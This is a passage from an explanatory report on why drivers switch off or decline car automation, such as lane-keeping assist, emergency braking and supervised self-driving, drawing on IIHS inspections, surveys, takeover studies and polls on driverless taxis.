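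Two other meta-analyses from 2025 had similar results. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI among consumers of 0.21. This is compatible with the split between 0.27 and −0.50, since an average over many tasks can hide a preference for AI in some of them. They argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance depended on an AI's capability, but also on its role, range of expertise and how human it seemed.

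The articles in the *Psychological Bulletin* analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so its averages describe opinions of much weaker AI than people use now. If people now see AI as more capable, the framework predicts more appreciation of AI for impersonal tasks. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, so drivers who praise a feature in a survey may still leave it switched off.

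## Why drivers switch off warnings and automatic corrections

People who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to lose confidence in it, and drivers see many mistakes from warning systems. Even a very good system gives mostly false alerts if the danger it warns about is rare enough.

### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A collision warning catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alert in 1 of every 1,000 safe minutes. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that an alert is real:

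P(hazard given an alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9% of alerts correspond to a real hazard, because safe minutes far outnumber hazardous ones. The table shows the results over a million minutes for this system and three variations.

| System | Real alerts | False alerts | Missed hazards | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99 | 1,000 | 1 | 9% |
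| Catches every hazard | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false alerts | 99 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| Ten times fewer false alerts, but catches only 90% of hazards | 90 | 100 | 10 | 47% |

Cutting false alerts makes alerts much more believable, while catching the last missed hazard barely helps. For 90% of alerts to be real, the system could give only one false alert in about 91,000 safe minutes. The last row is closer to the choice designers usually face, because a less sensitive system gives fewer false alerts but also misses more hazards.

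An alert that is probably false can still be worth a glance at the road. In the original system, the chance of a hazard is 0.01% before an alert and 9% after one, about 900 times higher. But a driver who makes 300 half-hour trips a year would get nine false alerts and about one real one, and she would probably have seen that hazard anyway. If she overlooks 1 hazard in 100, the system will alert her to one she has missed about once in 110 years, so she might understandably decide that she doesn't need it.

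Lane departure warnings can sound much more often than this, and many of the needless ones are technically correct. The car detects that it is crossing a line without a turn signal, but the driver is changing lanes on purpose, so she learns nothing from the alert.

### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and relaxing a little when there is no alert "reliance", a narrower use of the word than usual. False alarms reduce compliance because drivers learn to check alerts before acting or to ignore them, while misses reduce reliance because drivers learn to keep looking for themselves. Chancey and colleagues found this split in their flight experiment.

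Misses may do less harm to a driver's habits than false alarms. A driver who looks over her shoulder because her blind-spot warning has missed cars is doing what she should do anyway. If the warning often sounds for no reason, she may learn to ignore it, and then it cannot help her when she forgets to look. She also has far more chances to notice false alarms than misses. In the example above, the system misses a hazard about once in 110 years of her driving.

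A driver can ignore a beep, but needless braking or steering changes how the car moves, and she has to hold the wheel against a steering correction. She can be sure of avoiding the next needless correction only by switching the feature off beforehand.

### What researchers found in parked cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, has studied drivers' choices by inspecting cars that owners bring to dealerships for service. In an early study of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on, but all but one had forward collision warning on. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports a larger study of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers, inspected in 2016. Lane systems were on in 51% of them, while at least 90% had their other crash-avoidance features on.

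This had changed by 2023. That year, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino collected data on 2,384 vehicles at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, for *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2024). Lane systems were on in 87% of the vehicles. Nearly all these vehicles could correct the steering as well as warn the driver, and the table shows which settings their drivers had chosen.

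| Manufacturer | Main lane alert besides a visual one | Both functions off | Warning only | Steering correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Vibration | 22% | 42% | 35% |
| Honda | Vibration, then sound | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Hyundai | Sound | 34% | 7% | 58% |
| Kia | Sound | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Mazda | Driver chooses | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Volvo | Vibration | 7% | 4% | 89% |

The 87% figure is partly due to the mix of cars. Mazdas and Volvos made up 60% of the sample because Cox and colleagues deliberately spent longer at those dealerships. If all six manufacturers counted equally, the average would be about 77%, still well above 51%. Use of steering correction rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo between the two studies, while at Mazda it was already near its maximum.

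Drivers seem to mind vibration less than sound. In 2016, warnings were on in 54% of vehicles that vibrated the seat or steering wheel and 46% of those that beeped. In 2023, the two manufacturers that relied mainly on sound had the lowest rates of warnings switched on. Cox and colleagues also cite a large field study in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Lane warnings were on twice as much in their cars as in cars that could only beep.

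How easily a driver can switch the system off also matters. In 2016, most cars had a button for this, but drivers of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several steps in a menu, and 86% of XC90s had the system on. In 2023, the system was on in 93% of cars where it was switched off through a menu and 81% of cars with a button. After allowing for differences such as manufacturer and mileage, Cox and colleagues found that systems switched off through a menu were 15% more likely to be on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Putting the switch in a menu presumably doesn't make anyone trust the feature more, so some of the increase in use since 2016 may have had nothing to do with trust.

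Some Mazdas had a button that switched off several features for one trip and a menu that held the lasting setting. The researchers recorded the menu setting, so a driver who pressed the button on every trip would still have counted as a user. Leaving out these 254 cars lowers the overall rate only from 87% to 85%.

Better performance probably helped too. An earlier IIHS study found that drivers were more likely to leave correction systems on if the systems steered sooner and prevented more drifts. In another, drivers who thought a system detected lane lines consistently were more likely to say they would keep it on all the time. Drivers were not randomly assigned to these systems, however, so the differences could partly reflect who buys which car.

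### What drivers tell surveys

Surveys find more switching off than the dealership inspections do, and the organisations that pay for the surveys often have an interest in the subject. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports a 2026 survey that Dick Lovett, a British dealership group, commissioned. Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research* (2025) announced a survey for AAMI, one of the group's insurance brands. Mulach's *Driver assistance tech can save lives* describes Australian research for another insurer, IAG. The consumer organisation Which? ran its own survey in Britain.

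| Survey | Respondents | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Which?, January 2025 | Over 1,500 UK car owners | 54% turn off at least one of five features at least some of the time, and 42% turn off lane-keep assist |
| AAMI, June 2025 | 2,007 Australian drivers | One in five had disabled a safety feature |
| Dick Lovett, summer 2026 | 1,350 UK motorists | Nearly 18% avoid lane-keeping assist, and 21.3% disable automatic emergency braking |
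| IAG, published August 2026 | 2,000 Australian drivers of cars with these features | 60% turn off at least one |

The two Australian results may be compatible, because IAG's researchers surveyed only people whose cars had assistance features, whereas AAMI's sample represented car drivers in general. If a third of AAMI's respondents had such features and 60% of those had turned one off, they would make up 20% of the whole sample.

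Lane features are usually the least popular. In IAG's project, researchers also observed 50 drivers using six features, and lane-keeping assist drew the most negative comments. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% of more than 500 truck drivers turn it off. In the Dick Lovett survey, however, more respondents rejected emergency braking than lane features. According to AUTO BILD's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto*, only 35% of drivers in a German study were "very satisfied" with their assistance systems, and false alarms reduced acceptance.

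### The claim that 45% turn off lane-keeping assist

Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, write that nearly 45% of drivers report having turned off lane-keeping assist, and that one in five Australian motorists with driver-assist features has switched off at least one. The two figures cannot describe the same group of drivers, because anyone who has turned off lane-keeping assist has turned off at least one feature.

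The 45% almost certainly comes from the AAMI survey. Suncorp Group reports that one in five drivers had disabled a feature, then lists what "this group of drivers" had turned off or "dialled down". Lane departure warning and lane-keeping assist, counted together, come first at 45% of that group, or about 9% of all the drivers surveyed (0.20 × 0.45). AfMA, an association for fleet managers, also repeated the figure as 45% of drivers.

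The rate among drivers who have lane-keeping assist may well be above 9%, since drivers without it cannot turn it off. If half the respondents had it, for example, 9% of the sample would be 18% of those with the feature. Other sources report figures close to 45%, such as the 42% in the Which? survey, but these measure something different.

### Why surveys and inspections disagree

Which? counted people who turn a feature off at least some of the time, whereas IIHS recorded how it was set on one day. Suppose 100 drivers each turn off lane-keeping assist on one trip in ten, when they take a narrow country road. All 100 could tell a survey that they sometimes turn it off, but someone who checked their cars on a random trip would find it on in about 90. Asking whether drivers have ever turned a feature off raises the figure further, because it also counts people who did so only once, years ago.

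The cars differ as well. Cox and colleagues included only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. Many British cars switch lane-keeping assist back on at every start, so a driver who never wants it has to turn it off each time. Narrow roads and parked cars may also trigger more needless corrections in Britain than wide roads do in America. The American sample came from dealership customers in a mostly urban area with above-average incomes.

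Drivers may also misreport what their cars do. When the road-safety charity Brake surveyed 2,033 British drivers in 2023, 41% said they had switched off safety features, but only 36% knew for certain which features their car had. A driver who doesn't know that her car has lane-keeping assist cannot say whether it is on. An inspector can check whether it is on, but cannot tell from the setting whether the driver chose it.

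### Annoyance, lack of trust and other reasons

Few drivers who switch features off give lack of trust as the reason. In the AAMI survey, 69% of drivers who had disabled something called the features annoying, distracting or too sensitive, 23% believed they didn't need them, and only 13% said they didn't trust them. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some drivers must have given several reasons. Drivers who had disabled something made up a fifth of the sample, so those who cited distrust were fewer than 3% of all drivers surveyed.

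Distrust and annoyance overlap more than these percentages suggest. A driver who calls a feature too sensitive is complaining about its errors, yet AAMI grouped that answer with annoyance. Which? also combined the two, reporting that half of those who turned off lane-keep assist found it "either dangerous, annoying or distracting", although a driver who thinks it dangerous doesn't trust it. A needless alert can cause both distrust and annoyance, because it is a sign that the system makes mistakes and is also unpleasant to hear.

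One way to tell lack of trust from annoyance is to ask what would change the driver's mind. If she switched off a collision warning because she thought it would miss a real danger, good evidence that it catches 99% of dangers should persuade her to turn it back on. If she switched it off because of the beeping, the same evidence might make no difference, because she may already have believed the warning would work in an emergency. In the earlier comparison, lack of trust means she expects more errors, while annoyance means the feature takes more effort to use.

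Explanations based only on trust can therefore mislead. Insurance Business' *New IAG study* reports that IAG's research identifies trust, not information, as the main reason Australian drivers don't use these features. But participants in the same project called lane-keeping assist frustrating and annoying, and 72% of the drivers surveyed said they could benefit from more information or instruction.

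Some drivers have good reason for low trust. Eileen, a 75-year-old who spoke to Which?, said her Hyundai had shown the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80 mph. It also corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars, which she found terrifying. If her car errs as often as she believes, her low trust is well calibrated. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?* describes systems that read an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, or a three-tonne weight limit, "3 t", as 30. Such mistakes are more common in cheaper cars and in brands new to Britain, whose systems may have had less training on local roads.

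Drivers may reject a feature because they don't understand it. Haghani and colleagues point out that manuals are hard to read, salespeople often have little training, and one feature may have a dozen names across brands. A driver who doesn't know that lane-keeping assist needs clear markings may think it is faulty when it does nothing on an unsealed road. Other drivers never start using a feature. In the Dick Lovett survey, 25.9% of owners whose cars had adaptive cruise control never switched it on, and another 7% said they wouldn't know how to use it.

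Other drivers don't want the car to steer. In comments to Which?, one did not want the car to pull them back while they were avoiding cyclists or potholes, and others thought that keeping in lane was the driver's own job. More information about the system's accuracy would probably not persuade the second group. In the IIHS study, 42% of the Ford drivers had the warning on and the steering correction off. They may also not have wanted the car to steer, although some may just have left the settings as they were when they received the car.

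However, most drivers in that study accepted steering correction, which was on in 76% of the vehicles that had it. In 2016, drivers were 35% more likely to leave on a system that could correct the steering than one that only warned. Many drivers may object to abrupt or badly timed corrections rather than to correction itself. Haghani and colleagues cite Australasian crash-safety tests in which some cars made jerky steering movements that were hard to override.

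### Features that switch themselves back on

European law requires new cars to have speed assistance, a drowsiness warning, automatic emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping, and all four must come on whenever the car starts. Passingham explains that the law does not require ordinary lane-keep assist, which guides the car back towards the middle of its lane before there is an emergency. But Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, deducts points from a car that lacks it or doesn't turn it on by default. Britain had not adopted the European rules when Passingham wrote in 2025, though most cars sold there already followed them.

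A default of this kind could interrupt the loop by which distrust sustains itself. A driver who switched off lane-keeping assist after one bad experience will sometimes forget to switch it off again, and then she will see how it performs now. If a software update has fixed the fault, she may notice. If nothing has changed, she is reminded why she dislikes the feature, and turning it off may become a habit. IIHS left cars with this kind of default out of its counts because no one can tell what a driver wants from a feature that is always on at the start.

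Drivers may also switch off more than they want to. Passingham notes that in many cars, drivers cannot turn off lane-keep assist without also losing the emergency function. A driver who is tired of small corrections on country lanes can stop them only by giving up help in the rare case where the car is about to leave the road, even if she trusts the emergency function.

Manufacturers have had reasons to accept some annoyance. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that a car that intervenes sooner is easier to insure but more irritating to drive. This seems to conflict with the IIHS finding that drivers left systems on more often when they steered sooner. Perhaps drivers welcome early steering when the car is drifting but find it irritating when they have moved over on purpose. Passingham argues that a car can satisfy drivers and insurers,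 and points to expensive models with many sensors and extensive training on real roads. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has included more driving on real roads in its tests and taken into account how well the systems suit drivers.

A car's factory setting can matter just as much if it never resets. Cox and colleagues looked at systems that warn drivers who exceed the speed limit. According to its manual, one Mazda model came with this warning off, and only 22% of the Mazdas they inspected had it on. Three of the five Honda models they checked came with the warning on, and 78% of the Hondas had it on. Mazda and Honda drivers may have had similar opinions of speed warnings and just never changed the setting.

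Designers can also make alerts less frequent or less intrusive. Drivers had the audible speed warning on in 14% of cars that offered one, compared with 70% for visual warnings. Yet in an earlier IIHS survey, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, and 30% at 1 or 2 mph over. Cox and colleagues suggest showing a visual warning first and making a sound only if the driver doesn't slow down. They also suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of the speed limit. At 11% over, the alert would sound at about 28 mph on a 25 mph street, where a pedestrian might be crossing, and at about 78 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

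## Why drivers decline to let the car drive

Lane centring and adaptive cruise control act for as long as they are on, unlike a speed warning, which sounds only now and then. A driver on the motorway can take over for a few seconds and hand control back, switch them off for the rest of the trip, or stop using them altogether. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) calls any switch from automated to manual control a disengagement, whether the driver or the car starts it, and treats disuse as more lasting. A driver may disengage the automation many times a day and still rely on it for most of her driving.

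### First impressions

A driver trying partial automation for the first time is likely to notice how smoothly it steers and brakes. IIHS has twice studied drivers' first impressions by lending cars to staff. Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Skeptical of Adaptive Cruise Control, Lane Keeping Systems* (2018) describes the first study, in which 51 employees each drove one of five models for between a day and three weeks. All five had adaptive cruise control, and three also had lane centring. Drivers rated cruise control more highly in the two Audis and lane centring more highly in the Honda Civic. They preferred infrequent steering corrections and gradual changes in speed.

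In the second study, in 2019, 20 employees each made one short drive in five other cars. This time, Automotive World reports, drivers trusted lane centring less than adaptive cruise control across all the cars. More than three-quarters agreed that the cars changed speed smoothly and detected moving vehicles ahead, but fewer than half agreed that they consistently detected lane markings. One driver said of the steering corrections, "I felt kind of insulted by the car." Drivers' opinion of lane centring also affected their overall rating more than their opinion of cruise control did.

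IIHS had asked these drivers to use the features even at intersections and in other places where the manuals warn against it, so their impressions may have been worse than those of an owner who keeps to motorways. Problems were about twice as common on state highways and secondary roads as on interstates. In the online survey behind *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, experienced users of partial automation rated their cars highly for detecting lane markings and the car ahead, but lower for steering and changing speed smoothly. Part of the difference from the IIHS results may be that people who disliked the feature had stopped using it before they became experienced users.

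### Taking back control

Drivers initiate most disengagements themselves. For example, if the car runs closer to a lorry on a bend than the driver likes, she may turn the wheel, which switches off the lane centring. Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* covers a study of nearly 20,000 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation for motorways, and the car initiated only 0.5% of them.

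Drivers also hand control back and forth more than researchers had assumed. In a study of a hands-free system, they averaged 9.98 transfers of control per drive, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). Pnina Gershon of MIT, who led the study, had expected them to turn the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway. American Press concludes that drivers took over because they preferred to drive, not because of danger. The data don't establish this, because the researchers had recordings of 14 Cadillac drivers but no record of the drivers' reasons, as Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*.

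Schwager and colleagues collected drivers' reasons for intervening. They lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting and analysed data from 17 drivers. The cars controlled their own speed, slowing for speed limits, bends and vehicles ahead, while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded a spoken explanation. Drivers intervened once every 1.7 minutes on average, counting both pedal presses and small changes to the set speed.

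When each driver counted equally, personal preference explained 53.7% of interventions. Another 27.7% involved traffic that the system could not handle by design, such as red lights and junctions where the driver had to give way. Only 12.3% corrected wrong information from the map or sensors. The most common type of preference was a different speed on a straight road, and in about 85% of those cases the driver wanted to go faster than the legal limit. These drivers intervened because the car kept to the limit, and they had no reason to doubt that it could.

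Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system, with a correlation of −0.60. All 17 drivers said they would be happier if they had to intervene less. Schwager and colleagues found a significant correlation with satisfaction for interventions in situations the system was meant to handle (−0.53), but not for those in situations beyond its design (−0.32). Perhaps drivers are more forgiving when the system wasn't designed for the situation, but 17 people are too few to show that the two correlations really differ.

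A much larger set of records shows what the car was doing just before drivers stepped in. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They left out unclear cases and those in which the driver went on to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In the remaining 6,206, the driver was just following the road or the car ahead. In 65.6% of these takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off.

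Wang and Zhou wanted to know whether drivers step in when the car approaches another vehicle in a way that a person would not. They measured the approach by its looming, which is

looming = closing speed / distance to the vehicle ahead

Looming is the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead, divided by the distance between them. A car 50 metres behind a lorry and closing at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second, which rises to 0.2 at 25 metres if the closing speed stays the same. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over from the automation. They then used it to simulate one second of human driving from moments when the automation was in control. Drivers were more likely to take over the further the car's looming rose above the simulated driver's.

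This supports drivers who complain that the car brakes later than they would. But the model describes people who had just taken over, and they may have braked harder than usual, which could make ordinary automated driving look too bold by comparison.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off and the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision, measured in seconds, in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. A driver may therefore come closest to a collision while she is in control, and she may well still blame the automation.

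### What takeovers reveal about trust

Schwager and colleagues measured satisfaction, and Wang and Zhou recorded the road, the car and the driver's actions, so neither study can connect takeovers to ratings of trust. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of self-driving test cars run by Google and Mercedes-Benz, treats takeovers as a sign of how much drivers trust the automation. In months when the automation disengaged itself more often per mile, test drivers also took over more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They may have lost trust after seeing it fail, but they may also have spent those months on harder roads, where disengagements and takeovers would both be more common even if trust stayed the same.

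Simulator studies can measure both, and those described earlier linked takeovers to greater perceived risk as well as to lower trust.

Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla owners about Autopilot and about FSD Beta, an early version of the company's supervised self-driving system, which also works on ordinary streets. She counted how often they mentioned each reason within ten words of a term for disengaging. The table shows some of these counts, which are numbers of mentions, not people.

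| Reason for disengaging | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
| The driver expected the automation to fail | 138 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| Passengers felt uncomfortable | 28 |
| Sudden, harsh braking | 25 |
| Frustration or stress | 17 |
| Enjoyment of driving | 17 |
| Concern about angering or confusing other road users | 12 |

Many of these reasons involve low trust, especially the second. Others concern people who had no say in turning the automation on. One owner's wife said it would be time to get the divorce papers if the owner used FSD Beta with her in the car again. An owner in that position might switch the automation off on family trips and still use it when driving alone, while trusting it equally in both cases.

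Drivers who expected a failure often took over before the car had made its manoeuvre, so they could not find out whether it would have failed. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," one told Nordhoff. Early takeovers therefore help distrust persist. Suppose the driver on the motorway takes over on 10 bends in 1,000, and the car would have left its lane on only one of them. If she counts every takeover as a failure, she will think the feature fails ten times as often as it does. She could correct her estimate by waiting to see what the car does, but that would be dangerous.

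### Sudden braking

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" for an obvious failure, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. One of Nordhoff's interviewees was driving on an interstate in perfect weather when the car braked from 80 miles an hour to about 40. The driver then left the automation off for about a month. Another interviewee's car did the same on an empty desert road with a clear view for ten miles ahead. Owners associated the problem with Tesla's switch from radar to cameras alone, and worried about being hit from behind.

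Phantom braking is a false alarm that the driver can't predict. She can plan around a car that drifts only on tight bends, but nothing on an empty road shows her when the car will brake. In the simulated plants, even small faults damaged trust when they were unpredictable, and phantom braking is also a large fault.

Unexpected hard braking also makes partial automation less useful on easy roads, where drivers tend to use it and where it would otherwise help most. If the car can brake hard in an empty desert, drivers have to be ready even there, and supervising it takes about as much work as it does on other roads.

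The driver who gave up for a month did go back. Others returned whenever the software changed. One owner tested each new release of FSD Beta on the same stretches of road, stopped using it if it did something really bad a few times, and tried again with the next update. Deliberate trials like this can break the loop of distrust. An update gives the driver a reason to think her bad experience no longer applies, and repeating the route lets her compare versions.

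Most drivers probably don't go to this trouble. Nordhoff recruited her interviewees from online forums and social media, many of them groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Someone who found lane centring unpleasant in a family car, turned it off and never thought about it again would not have joined such a group. We can therefore tell from the interviews that people can return to automation after a fright, but not how many do.

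### The work of supervising

Several owners had stopped using the automation even though they did not think it was dangerous. One said safety was not what put them off FSD Beta: "I don't want to babysit the car, so I'd rather just drive myself." Another avoided it on one trip because they were tired and it needs constant attention. Tiredness led the driver in the earlier example to turn lane centring on, but it can have the opposite effect if it makes watching the car harder than driving it.

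A simple calculation shows how interruptions add to this work. Suppose, as an illustration, that an hour of driving by hand takes 10 units of effort, an hour of watching the automation takes 6, and each takeover takes 1. Then

effort with automation = 6 + number of takeovers per hour

However much the driver trusts the car, the automation saves her effort only if she takes over fewer than four times an hour. If she must also switch it back on each time, a takeover takes 2 units of effort and the limit drops to two. At the Porsche drivers' rate of about 35 interventions an hour, the system would save effort only if each one took less than about 0.11 units, which may be realistic for a tap on a lever but hardly for an emergency stop.

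Manufacturers differ in how much they require of a driver who takes over the steering. For IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Alexandra Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering when the driver does this. A Tesla driver then has to turn the system back on, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the driver has returned to the middle of the lane and let go of the wheel.

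Mueller showed the owners videos of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. Owners whose systems stay on were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving. Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they find it "a pain to reactivate the system again and again". Most owners believed their system stayed on, even when it did not, so the effect does not seem to depend on knowing how the car works.

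The same nuisance could thus lead one driver to let the car steer when she should take over, and another to make the opposite error of leaving the automation off. The survey could detect only the first error, because it included only regular users. It also relied on what people said they would do. Owners had chosen their own cars, though each group contained one system that allows hands-free driving and one that does not.

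Drivers do not necessarily find supervision easier when they no longer have to hold the wheel. In IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, more people preferred lane centring that required their hands on the wheel to a hands-free version. Many thought the hands-free version would make driving more stressful. Respondents also overwhelmingly wanted to start lane changes themselves instead of having the car start them.

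### Who pays for supervised self-driving

In autumn 2025 Tesla told investors that paying customers for its supervised system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), made up 12% of its fleet, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. InsideEVs reports 1.1 million active subscriptions at the end of that year. EVwire, citing the company's shareholder update, reports 1.48 million by the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, and says that over 55% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription.

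The fleet figure and the 55% figure cover different cars, so they don't show that 88% of owners distrusted the system in 2025 or that trust then rose sharply. The fleet includes older cars and cars in countries where the system was not available, while the 55% covers only new cars in North America. Tesla was also changing how it sold the system, replacing the one-time purchase with a subscription at $99 a month, according to Particle News. A buyer who is unsure about the system can now try it for a month, whereas before she might have had to risk a much larger sum. A driver who trusts it completely may not think it worth almost $1,200 a year if she makes only a few motorway trips.

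People who have paid for the system also don't necessarily use it. Tesla's count of active subscriptions includes people who bought the system outright. Stumpf's *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* puts monthly subscription revenue at more than $65 million. If all monthly subscribers paid $99, that would be about 660,000 people, fewer than half of the total. The rest would be owners who had paid up front, some perhaps years ago. They presumably remain in the count even if they never turn the system on.

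Willingness is better tested when drivers don't have to pay for the feature. Tesla leaves free trials out of its figures, but one experiment came close to such a test. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) had people who were new to partial automation commute for six to eight weeks in one of five car models that had it. On interstates, the participants used it more than 70% of the time. They used it less when the road was more demanding, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it rather than rejecting it outright.

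This figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary owners, because Cooper and colleagues had advised participants to use the automation whenever they thought it safe. Even so, it makes the 12% look like a poor measure of distrust, since most people will let a car steer on an easy road when given one and asked to try.

### Riding without a driver

Two reasons for refusing partial automation, having to supervise it and having to buy it, do not apply to passengers in a driverless taxi. Yet when YouGov asked 1,002 US adults to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% chose the human driver. In a British YouGov poll in October 2025, 85% chose the human driver and 6% the driverless taxi.

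Lack of trust probably explains much of this. In the American poll, 74% trusted driverless taxis "not very much" or "not at all", and 53% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances. Confidence in one's own driving is a less likely explanation. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) describes a 2025 survey of British drivers in which 73% trusted their own judgement more than a self-driving car's systems. But the alternative to a driverless taxi is a stranger's driving, which people generally rate lower than their own.

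Few of the people answering such polls have tried a driverless car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*), 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

A ride may well reassure people, as repeated use reassured drivers in simulators. But Pew Research Center did not survey the same people before and after a ride, and those who were already comfortable would have been more likely to take one. This alone could account for the whole gap. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 70 were very comfortable and about 50 had ridden in a driverless car, with 20 people in both groups. If no ride had changed anyone's mind, comfortable people would have had to be about nine times as likely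 to ride as everyone else (20 of 70, or 29%, compared with 30 of 930, or 3%). That is quite possible for a new service in a few cities.

In the same figures, 60% of people who had been in a driverless car did not describe themselves as very comfortable with it, which suggests that many ride without much confidence. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) separates reported trust, the intention to hand over control, and actual use. All three can differ, as when someone who doubts the car and plans never to use it gets in because a friend has ordered it.

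In November 2026, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reported that most Londoners felt uncomfortable with self-driving cars, even though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Some may be waiting until then to use one. In a June 2026 survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority, 29% said they were likely to use driverless passenger vehicles, while 42% opposed introducing them. The most common worries about using them were their response to emergencies and other unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). Apart from the driving itself, only 17% had at least a fair amount of trust in the operating companies to handle personal data.

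Nationality explains little about any one person's view of driverless cars. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57% of adults were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses. The rest was between people in the same country. National averages do still differ. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

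Some of the unease has nothing to do with how the car drives. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that British people's greatest fear about driverless cars is job losses. Londoners in the June survey named safety first, perhaps because the question was about using the vehicles and so made them think about the ride. In the 29 countries, about six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, but that was a separate question from the one about riding in a driverless car, and someone could worry about one and not the other.

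A long record of safe driving might persuade someone who fears a crash to ride in a self-driving car. It would not persuade someone who refuses because taxi drivers will lose their work, and it could strengthen that objection, since cars that drive better can replace more drivers.

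## When refusing automation is a mistake and when it is reasonable

Someone who refuses a driverless taxi to protect taxi drivers' jobs may know perfectly well that the car is safer. Refusing a feature is a mistake only if it would lower this person's risk on the roads she uses, she would supervise it as much as it requires, and the gain is worth more than whatever the feature costs her. For a feature that prevents crashes, the last condition is

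her crashes per year × share the feature would prevent × cost of a crash > yearly cost of leaving it on

This comparison counts only the kinds of crash the feature can affect, and the drawbacks of leaving it on include expense, effort and annoyance. Unlike the earlier comparison, it uses the true rates rather than the driver's beliefs about them.

A driver can therefore make a mistake without being unreasonable. Suppose her last car braked for shadows, and nobody has told her that her new one doesn't. Switching off emergency braking may be sensible given what she knows, even though she would be better off leaving it on.

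### Emergency braking and lane-keeping

Automatic emergency braking has the strongest evidence of preventing crashes. In *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool data, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 41.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.2% to 46.9%.

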